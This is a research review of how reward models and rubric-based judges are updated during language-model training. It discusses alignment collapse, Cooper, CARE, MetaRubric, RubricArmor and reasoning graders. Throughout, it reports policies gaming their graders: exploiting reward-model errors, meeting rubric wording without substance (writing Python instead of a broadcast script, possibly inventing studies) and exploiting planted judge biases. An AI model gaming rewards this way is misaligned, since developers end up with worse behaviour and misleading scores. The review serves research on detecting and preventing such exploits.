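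- J(θ, φ) is the average score that the reward model gives the policy's answers, minus the KL penalty.
- L(θ, φ) is the reward model's average error on labelled answers from that policy.

Retraining chooses the weights φ*(θ) that make L as small as possible. Once the reward model has caught up with the policy, the policy's objective is therefore

F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

The policy's weights appear twice in this expression, so the chain rule gives two terms:

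dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, multiplies the effect of the reward model's weights on the score by the effect of the policy on those weights.

To find dφ*/dθ, they use the fact that the slope of L with respect to φ is zero at its minimum. This holds for every policy, so the slope must stay at zero as θ changes:

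(∂²L/∂φ²) (dφ*/dθ) + ∂²L/∂φ∂θ = 0

Solving for dφ*/dθ and substituting it into the gradient gives

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ − (∂J/∂φ) (∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ (∂²L/∂φ∂θ)

The last factor describes how a change in the policy's answers changes the gradient of the reward model's training loss. The inverse curvature in the middle determines how far the reward model's weights move in response, and ∂J/∂φ converts that movement into a change in score.

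### A small example

An invented example in which each model has one parameter shows why the second term matters. Let θ be the length of the policy's answers in hundreds of words, and let their true quality be 4θ − θ². Quality peaks at 200 words and returns to zero at 400. The reward model can only award a fixed number of points, φ, per hundred words, so its score is φθ. There is no KL penalty.

If the label source gives the true quality of answers of length θ, the reward model fits it exactly with φ* = 4 − θ. The usual gradient is the points per hundred words, also 4 − θ. The steering term is ∂J/∂φ × dφ*/dθ = θ × (−1) = −θ. The two add up to 4 − 2θ, the slope of true quality.

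| Answer length | True quality | Usual gradient | Steering term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| 200 words | 4 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 300 words | 3 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| 400 words | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

A policy that follows the total gradient stops lengthening its answers at 200 words. If it instead takes small steps along the usual gradient, and the reward model is retrained after each step, its answers grow to 400 words, at which point they are worthless. Retraining would not change the reward model at that point, so a reward model can be stable even when the policy's answers are bad.

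The gap between the reward model's score and true quality would not reveal the problem either. The gap is zero immediately after each retraining, because the model's scores are exactly right for the answers it was just retrained on. But it wrongly predicts that slightly longer answers would be better. To detect the problem, a developer would have to notice that the reference score had peaked and begun to fall.

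### Alignment collapse and its assumptions

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for this failure of ordinary iterated training to reach the best policy. They describe it as a feedback loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. In their slightly different informal account, retraining may correct the exploited error, but by then the policy has moved on to answers for which the reward model has few labels, and it finds new errors there.

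Their simplest experiment resembles the length example. The policy chose 50 numbers, of which only three affected true quality, and the reward model could only add up the numbers with fixed weights. Under ordinary retraining, the policy put more and more into the 47 irrelevant numbers. Its score stayed high while true quality dropped.

The derivation assumes that the developer retrains the reward model nearly to completion between policy updates and that all the functions involved are smooth. Its strongest assumption is that the reward model's error curves upwards in every direction, so that there is a single best set of weights, which is not generally true of large neural networks. Gauthier and colleagues checked a small network at 81 points during training and found at least one direction of downward curvature every time. The formula may still be a useful guide to what the policy should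 take into account, but the derivation does not prove that it holds for real reward models.

### The proposed correction

The remedy that they propose, foresighted policy optimisation, puts the missing term back into the policy's objective. Calculating the exact term would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the reward model, which is impractical. They therefore replace it with an approximation. For a reward model trained to predict quality directly, the corrected score of an answer is

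r − γ s (r − U)

where r is the reward model's score, U is the answer's true quality, γ sets the strength of the correction, and s measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's weights. The correction lowers the score of an overrated answer and raises that of an underrated one.

Suppose answer A has a score of 8 and a true quality of 5, while answer B has a score of 7 and a true quality of 7. Ordinary training favours A because its score is higher. If γs is 0.5 for both, A's corrected score is 8 − 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 6.5 and B's remains 7, so training favours B.

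This "relaxed" version requires knowing the true quality of every answer, which would make a reward model largely unnecessary. A second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the reward model was probably overrating it, and the correction lowers the score further. For a reward model trained on pairs of answers, the calculation uses the change in the difference between their scores.

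Both versions rely on accurate labels. In the length example, the total gradient follows the slope of the quality that the label source reports. If labellers overrated long answers, a policy trained with the total gradient would make its answers longer. The correction addresses the policy's influence on the reward model but does not fix the label source's mistakes.

### Results with a language model

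Gauthier and colleagues tested the correction on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short answers. The team picked the answer with the highest corrected or uncorrected score and trained the policy to make that answer more likely. They updated the reward model after every four prompts, which is closer to updating it inside the training loop than to the long rounds Wolf and colleagues used.

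They then had each trained model answer the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without being told which model had written them.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's share, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction against ordinary retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
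| Lookahead correction against ordinary retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed against lookahead correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the correction did not visibly harm general ability.

The larger gain came from the version that a developer could not normally use. The comparison was also unfair because that version used labels for all eight candidate answers to each prompt, while ordinary retraining used only the label for the chosen answer.

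The lookahead version is the practical one, but the evidence for it is weak. Counting each tie as half a win reduces its share to 52.5%. The team reports a 2.9% probability that chance alone would produce a lead at least this large, using a test that considers only leads in the expected direction. A test for leads in either direction would give about 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold. Both tests account only for variation from the choice of questions. The team trained each model once, with one random seed, so the difference between two runs of the same method could be as large as the difference between methods.

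A further doubt concerns the labels, which came from a frozen copy of the same Llama model. It rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the answer's words, so training treated typical output from the original model as good. The relaxed correction may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to where it started, much as a KL penalty does. Comparing the trained models with the original Llama model would help settle this, but the reported comparisons are only among the trained models.

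Some of the wins may also reflect caution, because Qwen3.5-9B was instructed to punish confident falsehoods, which favours a model that declines to answer. In one published example, the models had to complete the name of a Gulf state that begins with "United". The model trained with the relaxed correction replied that it had no information, while the model from ordinary retraining correctly named the United Arab Emirates.

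### Why retraining helped in one study and failed in the other

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining improved policies over successive rounds, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it could make them worse. The results are compatible because the studies differed in how much old data they kept, where each round started and how capable the reward model was.

Gauthier and colleagues examined two of these factors in a simulation. The policy chose ten numbers, and true quality peaked at one combination. The reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples. Under ordinary retraining, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away. Training on the 500 most recent samples did not reliably help, but keeping every sample since the start let the policy come close to the peak. Wolf and colleagues also found an advantage to pooling.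 Old comparisons help the reward model keep scoring other kinds of answer accurately, which it may otherwise stop doing as the policy stops producing them.

Enlarging the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units also removed most of the collapse, even with only 50 recent samples. The length example suggests why, since a reward model that can only award a fixed number of points per hundred words cannot represent a score that peaks at a certain length, and will mislead the policy however many labels it receives. A more flexible model could learn from answers of 280 and 320 words that the shorter ones are better. Wolf and colleagues likewise got better results with 160-million-parameter reward models than with 70-million-parameter ones.

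Restarting the policy probably gives a different kind of protection. Each new round starts with answers like those the reward model has already been trained on, and by then the pooled data also includes answers that earlier policies gave as they moved towards their exploits. Wolf and colleagues' worst runs lacked this protection because they kept training the same policy. They also used a small reward model and a fixed amount of data, which made the setup close to the one in which Gauthier and colleagues observed collapse. The two results may not share a cause, since a loss of variety in the policy's answers could explain Wolf and colleagues' runs without any steering of the reward model.

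The reward model's limited capacity also restricts what the Llama experiment can show about larger training runs. Gauthier and colleagues froze most of their reward model and trained only its final layer, which can do little more than reweight features the model already computes. In their simulations, collapse was most severe with this kind of restricted reward model. InternLM2's developers, by contrast, used reward models as large as the policies they were training. Nobody in these studies combined the correction with a fully trained reward model, pooled comparisons and a restarted policy, so it is unknown whether the correction adds anything to those simpler protections.

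## Updating the grader inside the training loop

Between rounds of retraining, the policy trains against an unchanged grader for a long time, 6,000 steps in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. A policy can find an exploit much sooner. In the runs where Wang and colleagues planted a bias in the judge, one exploit took hold at step 68. Some developers therefore change the grader while the policy is still training, either by updating a reward model's weights or by rewriting the rubric for a judge whose weights stay fixed.

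### Updating a reward model's weights

Cooper is a method for training on mathematics problems with known answers. A program can grade these, but Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Cooper* that the program they used, Math-Verify, was too strict. Math-Verify extracts the final result from an answer and compares it with the reference answer. On a test set, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct answers because it can only extract results written in formats it supports.

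They therefore trained VerifyRM, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 58,700 answers that Math-Verify and a language-model judge had graded the same way. On the test set, VerifyRM was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

Each training step begins with ordinary GRPO, with VerifyRM scoring 16 answers to every problem. Cooper then updates VerifyRM with one pair of answers per problem:

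1. It picks at random one of the policy's answers that Math-Verify accepted.
2. An assistant language model rewrites this answer into one of similar length that looks plausible but reaches a wrong result. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the new version, the assistant tries again.
3. The optimiser adjusts VerifyRM to score the correct answer above the wrong one, using the usual fitting rule for preference pairs.

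Cooper skips any problem that yields no valid pair. It uses Math-Verify mainly to identify correct answers, because the answers Math-Verify accepts are nearly always correct.

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average of the five scores. (For Qwen with the frozen reward model, the paper prints an average of 38.9, which doesn't match the individual scores.)

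| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| VerifyRM, frozen | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| VerifyRM, updated at each step (Cooper) | 58.0 | 42.7 |

Training against the frozen grader left both policies much worse than before. Accuracy collapsed starting around step 120, while the reward jumped to nearly the maximum of 1.0. When the grader was updated during training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

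VerifyRM's accuracy on the fixed test set stayed close to 89.7% during these updates, yet the policy exploited the frozen version and not the updated one. A developer who had tested the grader only on that set would have seen no reason to prefer the updated version.

The wrong answers in the pairs were rewritten correct answers, not exploits the policy had produced, so it isn't obvious why the updates worked. They may have worked because the two answers in a pair share most of their style but differ in correctness. Training on them would lead the grader to give correctness more weight relative to any stylistic habit the policy had picked up.

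Cooper's lead over Math-Verify alone was only about half a point, and the paper gives no measure of variation between training runs. Where a reliable checker exists, a developer could train on it directly and get nearly the same result. Updating the reward model during training kept it from failing, but this way of building pairs needs a checker, which developers lack for essays and medical advice.

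### Rewriting the rubric

For open-ended tasks, a developer can change the grading criteria instead. In Online Rubrics, a 2025 method by Rezaei and colleagues, a language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria. DR Tulu, a project that trains models to do long research tasks, uses a similar method called evolving rubrics, which compares all the policy's answers to the same prompt.

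Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, object that neither method gives the judge an answer known to be good. Two answers may differ in ways unrelated to quality, and without a good answer for comparison, the judge may fail to recognise a new exploit. Both methods also add criteria without removing any, so flawed criteria stay in the rubric and may conflict with new ones.

CARE supplies the missing example, which Li and colleagues call an anchor. Before training, GPT-4.1 wrote an answer to each of 10,000 prompts, with access to the prompt's rubric. Two other models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, checked each answer for false claims, unsafe content and failure to meet the rubric. Both models accepted 93.8% of the answers, and 9,000 of those became the training set. Human reviewers later approved 199 of 200 sampled answers.

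At each step, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 96 prompts, and a 72-billion-parameter judge scores them against the rubrics. For each prompt, the same judge then compares the top-scoring answer with the anchor in two stages.

In the first stage, the judge looks for exploits. For every criterion that the policy's answer met, the judge decides whether the answer met it in substance, as the anchor does, or only according to the wording. Differences in length or style don't count as exploits, and neither does honest but weaker work. If the judge finds an exploit, it rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be a script, and the policy wrote Python code. CARE added a criterion requiring a broadcast script.

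The second stage runs only if the judge finds no exploit. It identifies the most important difference in quality between the two answers and adds it to the rubric, either within an existing criterion or as a new one. The difference can favour either answer, so the anchor does not set an upper limit on quality. For a question about music and plant growth, the original criterion required detailed examples and specific studies, but the policy met it without naming any studies. The revision required at least two named studies or experiments. A policy could presumably meet that by inventing two studies, so a more specific criterion can also create a new exploit.

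### Why CARE examines only the top answer

Training reinforces high-scoring answers most, so errors in their scores do the most damage. Li and colleagues show this with an idealised form of training in which each step multiplies an answer's probability by exp(η × score) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. For two answers A and B, the result after T steps is

log [π_T(A) / π_T(B)] = log [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] + η × (sum over steps of r_t(A) − r_t(B))

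where π_T(A) is the probability of A after T steps, r_t(A) is its score at step t, and η is the step size. A small error in the scores therefore accumulates for as long as it goes uncorrected.

Suppose answer A has a true quality of 0.8 and answer B a true quality of 0.7, but the rubric overrates B by 0.2, so B scores 0.1 higher than A. Let η be 1, and let the policy start out 20 times as likely to write A as B. After 30 steps the two are equally likely, and after that the worse answer, B, becomes more likely. If the developer repairs the rubric after 10 steps, A is still about seven times as likely as B, and after another 10 steps it is again 20 times as likely. The calculation shows why early repair matters, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that any particular way of revising rubrics will reduce the error.

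### The veto reward

A criterion that forbids an exploit has little effect if it counts as just one item among many. Suppose a rubric has nine ordinary criteria and one of these prohibitions. An answer that uses the exploit and meets all nine ordinary criteria scores 0.9. An honest answer that meets seven of the nine and respects the prohibition scores 0.8, so training still favours the exploit. CARE prevents this by multiplying the score by zero if the answer breaks any prohibition:

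reward = (share of criteria met) × (1 if the answer respects every prohibition, otherwise 0)

The exploit now scores 0 and the honest answer still scores 0.8. But a mistaken prohibition also eliminates the reward for good answers. When two stronger models audited the judge's decisions about exploits, both agreed with 95.2% of them and both rejected 4.3%.

### Results over 300 steps

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, for 300 steps with each method. During training, Gemini 3 Pro compared the policy's answers to 300 held-out prompts with GPT-4.1's anchor answers. With the original, static rubrics, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against exploits delayed the decline until about step 220. The win rate kept rising only with CARE, reaching 47% at the end of the main run. In three repeat runs with CARE,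 it averaged 24% at step 100, 35% at step 200 and 45% at step 300.

Gemini 3 Pro had also helped select the anchors, so it was not a fully independent judge. But CARE's policy also improved steadily against Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, an opponent that had played no part in training. The policy's win rate rose from 16% before training to 69%, though the other methods were not tested against this opponent.

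The next table compares the methods on three benchmarks. Arena-Hard-2.0 gives the policy difficult user requests and measures how often a judge prefers its answers. InfoBench and FollowBench test how well a model follows detailed instructions. The FollowBench score here counts an answer only if it satisfies every constraint.

| Training method | Arena-Hard-2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
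| No training | 0.5 | 74.8 | 38.8 |
| Static rubrics | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Static rubrics with two general criteria | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| Online Rubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 | 61.1 |
| CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |
| CARE, repairs only | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| CARE, added quality criteria only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 65.2 |
| Repairs only, without the veto | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Repairs only, without the anchor | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
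| Imitating the anchors directly | 1.3 | 82.2 | 61.7 |

CARE scored highest on all three benchmarks, though every policy here was weak on Arena-Hard-2.0 compared with GPT-4, which scores 79.3. CARE also outscored static rubrics on these benchmarks with three other starting models. Online Rubrics did worse than static rubrics on both instruction-following tests, so changing the rubric during training does not always help.

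When revisions only fixed exploits, the win rate stayed fairly stable but ended 23 points below full CARE. When they only added quality criteria, the win rate rose quickly, peaked around step 200 and then fell. Fixing exploits seems to have protected the policy from overoptimisation, while much of the improvement in its answers came from the added criteria. CARE's lead over static rubrics is therefore larger than the benefit of fixing exploits alone.

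CARE also reacts more slowly than its step-by-step design suggests. A revised rubric affects training only when its prompt comes up again, which takes about 94 steps with 9,000 prompts in batches of 96. In 300 steps, most prompts came up about three times, so only two revisions to each rubric could affect the policy. Each repair applies to a single prompt, so if the policy starts mixing languages on many prompts, the judge has to catch the problem separately on each one. In Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment, errors shared across problems were the most harmful, so it might help to copy a repair to similar prompts.

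These revisions make the training score harder to interpret. The score dipped around steps 100 and 200, when prompts returned with stricter rubrics. To compare the grader's score with a reference judge's, a developer would have to score every checkpoint with the same saved rubric.

### What CARE adds to the running cost

CARE adds one comparison per prompt, or 96 per step, to the grading of 1,536 answers. This raised the average time per step from 318 to 449 seconds (41%), or from about 27 to 37 hours over 300 steps. Each comparison is long because the judge reads two answers, writes an analysis and then writes out the whole rubric again. The number of comparisons does not grow if the policy writes more answers per prompt, so the relative increase in time would be smaller in runs that spend longer generating answers. Producing and checking the anchors is additional one-off work.

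Li and colleagues suggest making the comparisons only periodically, or only for prompts where exploitation seems likely. Neither option has any results yet.

### Clarifying criteria between stages

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) starts from the narrower problem of judges crediting content that isn't there. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. In another example, a criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived, and the judge marked it as met because the answer mentioned that guidelines vary by region.

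Part of MetaRubric's remedy stays the same throughout training. For every criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. A second reward comes from a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer.

The rubric itself changes between stages of policy training. At the end of each stage, MetaRubric sorts the criteria into groups by importance and by how they depend on the facts of the prompt. It then gives more weight to groups that the policy fails more often than average:

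new weight = old weight × exp(0.1 × (group's failure rate − average failure rate))

If the policy fails one group 60% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%, that group's weight rises by about 2%. Other rules keep each weight within a factor of 1.2 of its starting value and prevent minor criteria from outweighing important ones.

MetaRubric also rewrites ambiguous criteria. A language model reads one of the policy's recent answers and proposes clearer wording for a single criterion. The new wording must improve agreement with reference verdicts by more than two percentage points on 20 held-out cases, and a separate review must confirm that the requirement hasn't changed. Fan and Yoon report that 45% of the criteria for their HealthBench run changed at least once. That figure is hard to reconcile with their published settings, which allow at most one proposal per stage.

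MetaRubric has to keep the requirement the same, so it can close loopholes in wording but, unlike CARE, cannot add a missing criterion.

In tests on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter policy, MetaRubric raised accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench from 8.8 before training to 13.0. Ordinary GRPO with a static rubric reached 10.6, but Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3 without any of MetaRubric's changes. MetaRubric did better than Dr. GRPO in most of the other tests, though usually by a point or two at most, and each result comes from a single training run.

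### Repairing the rubric before training

CARE and MetaRubric both react to answers the policy has already written. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise dynamic rubrics for this, because an exploit must appear in training before they can correct it. In CARE, the exploit must also become the top-scoring answer to its prompt, and the policy then keeps the reward for that exploit until the prompt comes up again.

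The RubricArmor method looks for exploits before training starts. A language model writes a rubric for each prompt, and an attacker, which is the same model with different instructions, tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, one answer named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. A rubric that checked only the capital's name would accept that answer. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that cannot see the rubric decides whether the flaw is real and serious. A repair step then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without a change.

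On nine test sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the initial rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out complete flawed answers. The average number of criteria in one set of tests rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

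Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three policies on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. It raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.6% to 24.3%, while training with the initial rubrics raised it to 18.2%.

However, with 128 prompts per batch and three passes over the data, these runs lasted only about 47 updates, while the static rubrics in the CARE experiments took around 100 steps to start failing. The comparison is rough because the batch sizes and prompts differed, but it leaves open whether repaired rubrics would keep working in longer training. Yang and colleagues did not compare RubricArmor with any method that updates rubrics during training.

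An attacker, though, can find only the flaws it tests for, while a policy in training tests the rubric with many thousands of answers and may find others by chance. Yang and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary. A developer could use RubricArmor to write the starting rubrics and a method like CARE to fix the flaws it missed.

### Better judgments or better timing?

The effects of better judgments and better timing are hardest to separate for CARE, because its judge had access to answers by GPT-4.1 and the judge with static rubrics did not.

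In one CARE ablation, training the policy to imitate the anchors gave much weaker results on Arena-Hard-2.0 than CARE itself, so the anchors were useful as more than examples to copy. Another ablation removed the anchor from the repair-only version to test continual updating without an outside source of good judgments, and the results were mixed. The policy did better on Arena-Hard-2.0 than it did with static rubrics, but worse on both instruction-following tests. The two auditing models both agreed with only 65% of the decisions about exploits, down from 95% with the anchor.

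The experiments did not include a version that used the anchors but kept the rubrics fixed during training. In such a version, the judge could have compared every answer with the anchor while scoring it, or the developers could have used the anchors to tighten each rubric once before the run. The second option might help, since RubricArmor improved its rubrics without any answers from the policy. Until someone runs that comparison, CARE's gain could be due largely to GPT-4.1.

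Cooper is less affected. The assistant that wrote Cooper's wrong answers was the same small model that the policy started from. Hong and colleagues chose it to avoid adding outside knowledge. The labels came from Math-Verify and the reference answers, and Math-Verify had already helped label the frozen reward model's training data, so neither the frozen nor the updated version had a stronger source of judgments. But the updated version received many more labelled pairs, including correct answers from the current policy. Training VerifyRM on the same number of extra pairs before a comparison run would have shown how much the timing mattered.

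MetaRubric comes closest to holding the source constant, because GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers, proposed the revisions, reviewed them and supplied the reference verdicts. When Fan and Yoon froze the criteria and weights but kept everything else, accuracy on HealthBench-Hard fell by 3.2 points. So a grader may be able to improve its own rubric without help from a stronger model. This may be because MetaRubric tests each revision before accepting it, whereas CARE applies its revisions immediately. MetaRubric's extra calls to GPT-5.4-mini also partly serve as more thinking time for the grader, spent on the criteria instead of on each verdict.

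Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy on the final rubric from the start. If updating helped only by producing a better rubric, this policy should have done at least as well as the one trained with MetaRubric. It scored 9.0, compared with MetaRubric's 13.0, which they take as evidence that the sequence of updates matters. But it also scored below the 10.6 that ordinary training achieved with the initial rubric. Either the final rubric suited only the later stages of training, or results vary so much between runs that both differences could be due to chance. One run per method is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

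## Ways to give a fixed grader more thinking time

A developer can change how much text a grader generates before each verdict without changing its weights or rubric. The most direct way is to adjust the length of its reasoning. Some models offer effort levels, such as low and medium. With others, the developer sets a maximum number of thinking tokens and forces a verdict when the grader reaches it.

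The developer can also sample several verdicts on the same answers and combine them. If the grader picks the better of two answers, the developer takes the majority verdict. If it scores each answer, the developer adds up each answer's scores. This only helps when the output varies between samples. A reward model returns the same number every time, so rerunning it doesn't help.

The grader can also use tokens to write its own criteria before it scores. Unlike a refreshed rubric, these criteria apply to a single verdict and come from the grader's existing training. Finally, some graders can use tools. For example, such a grader can write a short program to count the words in an essay instead of estimating the length.

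### More effort, or a new grader

In papers on "inference-time scaling" for graders, researchers often train a new grader to reason, using many thousands of labelled examples, and then let it generate more tokens. A developer who raises the effort of an existing grader could expect only the gain from the extra tokens, not the gain from training, which may come partly from the new labels.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first had two models write their own grading criteria without any further training. GPT-4o became slightly less accurate at picking the better answer, going from 76.1% to 75.9% on difficult chat questions and from 56.0% to 55.6% on instruction following. Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0% on the chat questions but slipped from 56.1% to 55.8% on instruction following. Both models improved on both sets when the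 team kept only criteria that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict, but that filter requires knowing the right verdict.

The team then trained Gemma to write criteria and critiques. The resulting grader averaged 69.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that didn't write criteria. Writing criteria therefore helped much more reliably after training than when the team instructed an unchanged model to do it.

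### Reward Reasoning Models

In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning judges, which they call Reward Reasoning Models (RRMs), to read a question and two answers, reason at length and name the better answer. They started from models that could already reason and trained them with GRPO, giving a reward of +1 for choosing the answer labelled as better and −1 otherwise. The training data contained about 420,000 pairs, with labels from existing preference datasets, GPT-4o and automatic checkers.

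DirectJudge, a grader trained for comparison, used the same data and starting models but gave its verdict without reasoning first. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set of answer pairs. Its reasoning category is mostly mathematics.

| Grader | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| RRM-7B, one verdict | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
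| RRM-7B, 16 verdicts | 92.1 | 71.5 | 81.3 | 93.8 | 84.8 |
| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| RRM-32B, one verdict | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM-32B, 16 verdicts | 96.1 | 81.4 | 91.6 | 98.6 | 91.9 |

When each model gives a single verdict, the RRMs' lead comes entirely from the reasoning category. In the other three categories, RRM-7B averaged 79.6% and DirectJudge-7B averaged 80.4%, while the larger RRM averaged 88.8% and the larger DirectJudge 90.2%. This is discouraging for open-ended tasks, where developers most need a language-model grader.

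Taking the majority of 16 verdicts removed about 15% of the smaller RRM's errors and 8% of the larger one's. If the errors had been independent, the majority vote would have left well under 1% of the pairs wrong. So most of the errors recur when the same grader judges the same pair again. Some may be disagreements with labels that are themselves debatable, which more thinking would not resolve either.

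Guo and colleagues also capped the number of thinking tokens, allowing 100 more for the verdict. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the cap for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But these models had learned to write responses of up to 8,192 tokens, and a low cap cuts them off in the middle of an argument. So part of the rise may come from no longer cutting responses short, and a model trained to reason briefly might lose less accuracy at a low cap.

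When there are more than two answers to grade, a developer can also run more comparisons. In one mathematics test, the RRMs chose among eight answers to each problem. A knockout tournament takes seven comparisons, while a full round robin, scored with chess-style Elo ratings, takes 28. With a knockout and one verdict per comparison, RRM-32B chose a correct answer for 90.0% of the problems. With Elo ratings and eight verdicts per comparison, it reached 90.5%, using 224 verdicts instead of seven. For 8.3% of the problems, none of the eight answers was correct, so the highest possible score was 91.7%. The extra verdicts closed a little under a third of the gap between 90.0% and that limit.

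### DeepSeek's grader

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a grader, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, from Gemma-2-27B. For each question, it writes criteria, critiques the answers against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers first trained it to imitate sampled critiques whose verdicts matched the labels, then used reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples.

The team shuffles the answers before each sample, then adds up each answer's scores across samples. Each sample has its own criteria, so the total can reflect several ways of judging the same answers. Eight verdicts also give a total between 8 and 80, which can separate two answers that would both get a 7 from a single verdict, and having fewer ties gives GRPO more training signal.

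The team also trained a meta reward model to predict whether a verdict is right. The total includes only the half of the verdicts that this model rates most likely to be right. The table gives average accuracy on the four benchmarks.

| Verdicts | All verdicts counted | Best half counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1, most probable text | 69.9 | – |
| 1, sampled at random | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

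The paper reports that using 32 verdicts scores 3.1 points higher than using one randomly sampled verdict. But a developer who used only one verdict would have the grader generate its most probable text, which already scores two points higher than the random sample. Compared with that verdict, eight verdicts add 0.7 points and 32 add 1.1, so going from eight to 32 adds 0.4 points and uses four times the tokens. A simpler judge that the team trained on compatible data gained nothing, scoring 67.8% with its single most probable verdict and 67.6% with eight sampled ones. The meta reward model adds more than the extra verdicts do, but it is a second trained grader, so using it involves more than giving the first grader extra time.

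One of the four benchmarks consists of pairs in which one answer is verifiably correct, so guessing would score 50%. DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 59.8% with one verdict and 60.4% with 32. With the correct answer in its prompt, it scored 91.6%. A large gain is expected when the grader can see the solution, but it shows that the grader mostly lacked information, which repeated verdicts could not supply.

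Liu and colleagues also argue that extra inference can improve a grader more than a larger model can. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter grader scored 88.5% with 32 verdicts, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter version with one verdict (88.4%). But the larger version was trained on only 50,000 sampled critiques, without reinforcement learning, so the comparison favours the smaller one.

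### A judge that runs code

Language models are bad at some kinds of checking, such as counting letters. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which graders compared two responses to a request for a letter to a friend. The letter had to be entirely in capitals and contain at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried to count the Os by reasoning in text. It counted 23 in one response and 20 in the other, and chose the wrong one. The team's own grader, TIR-Judge, wrote a few lines of code that counted 58 and 60 and found that the second response was not entirely in capitals.

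The next table gives accuracy on the same kind of verifiable pairs as in the DeepSeek test.

| Grader | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 65.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, unchanged | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B, trained to use code | – | 76.3 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, trained to use code | – | 75.7 |

Access to code hardly helped the unchanged Qwen models here, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 61.3% to 52.5% on a separate test of judging instruction following. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, benefited without training, mainly on pairs that tested instructions like the one about capitals, but its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93.4% to 90.1%.

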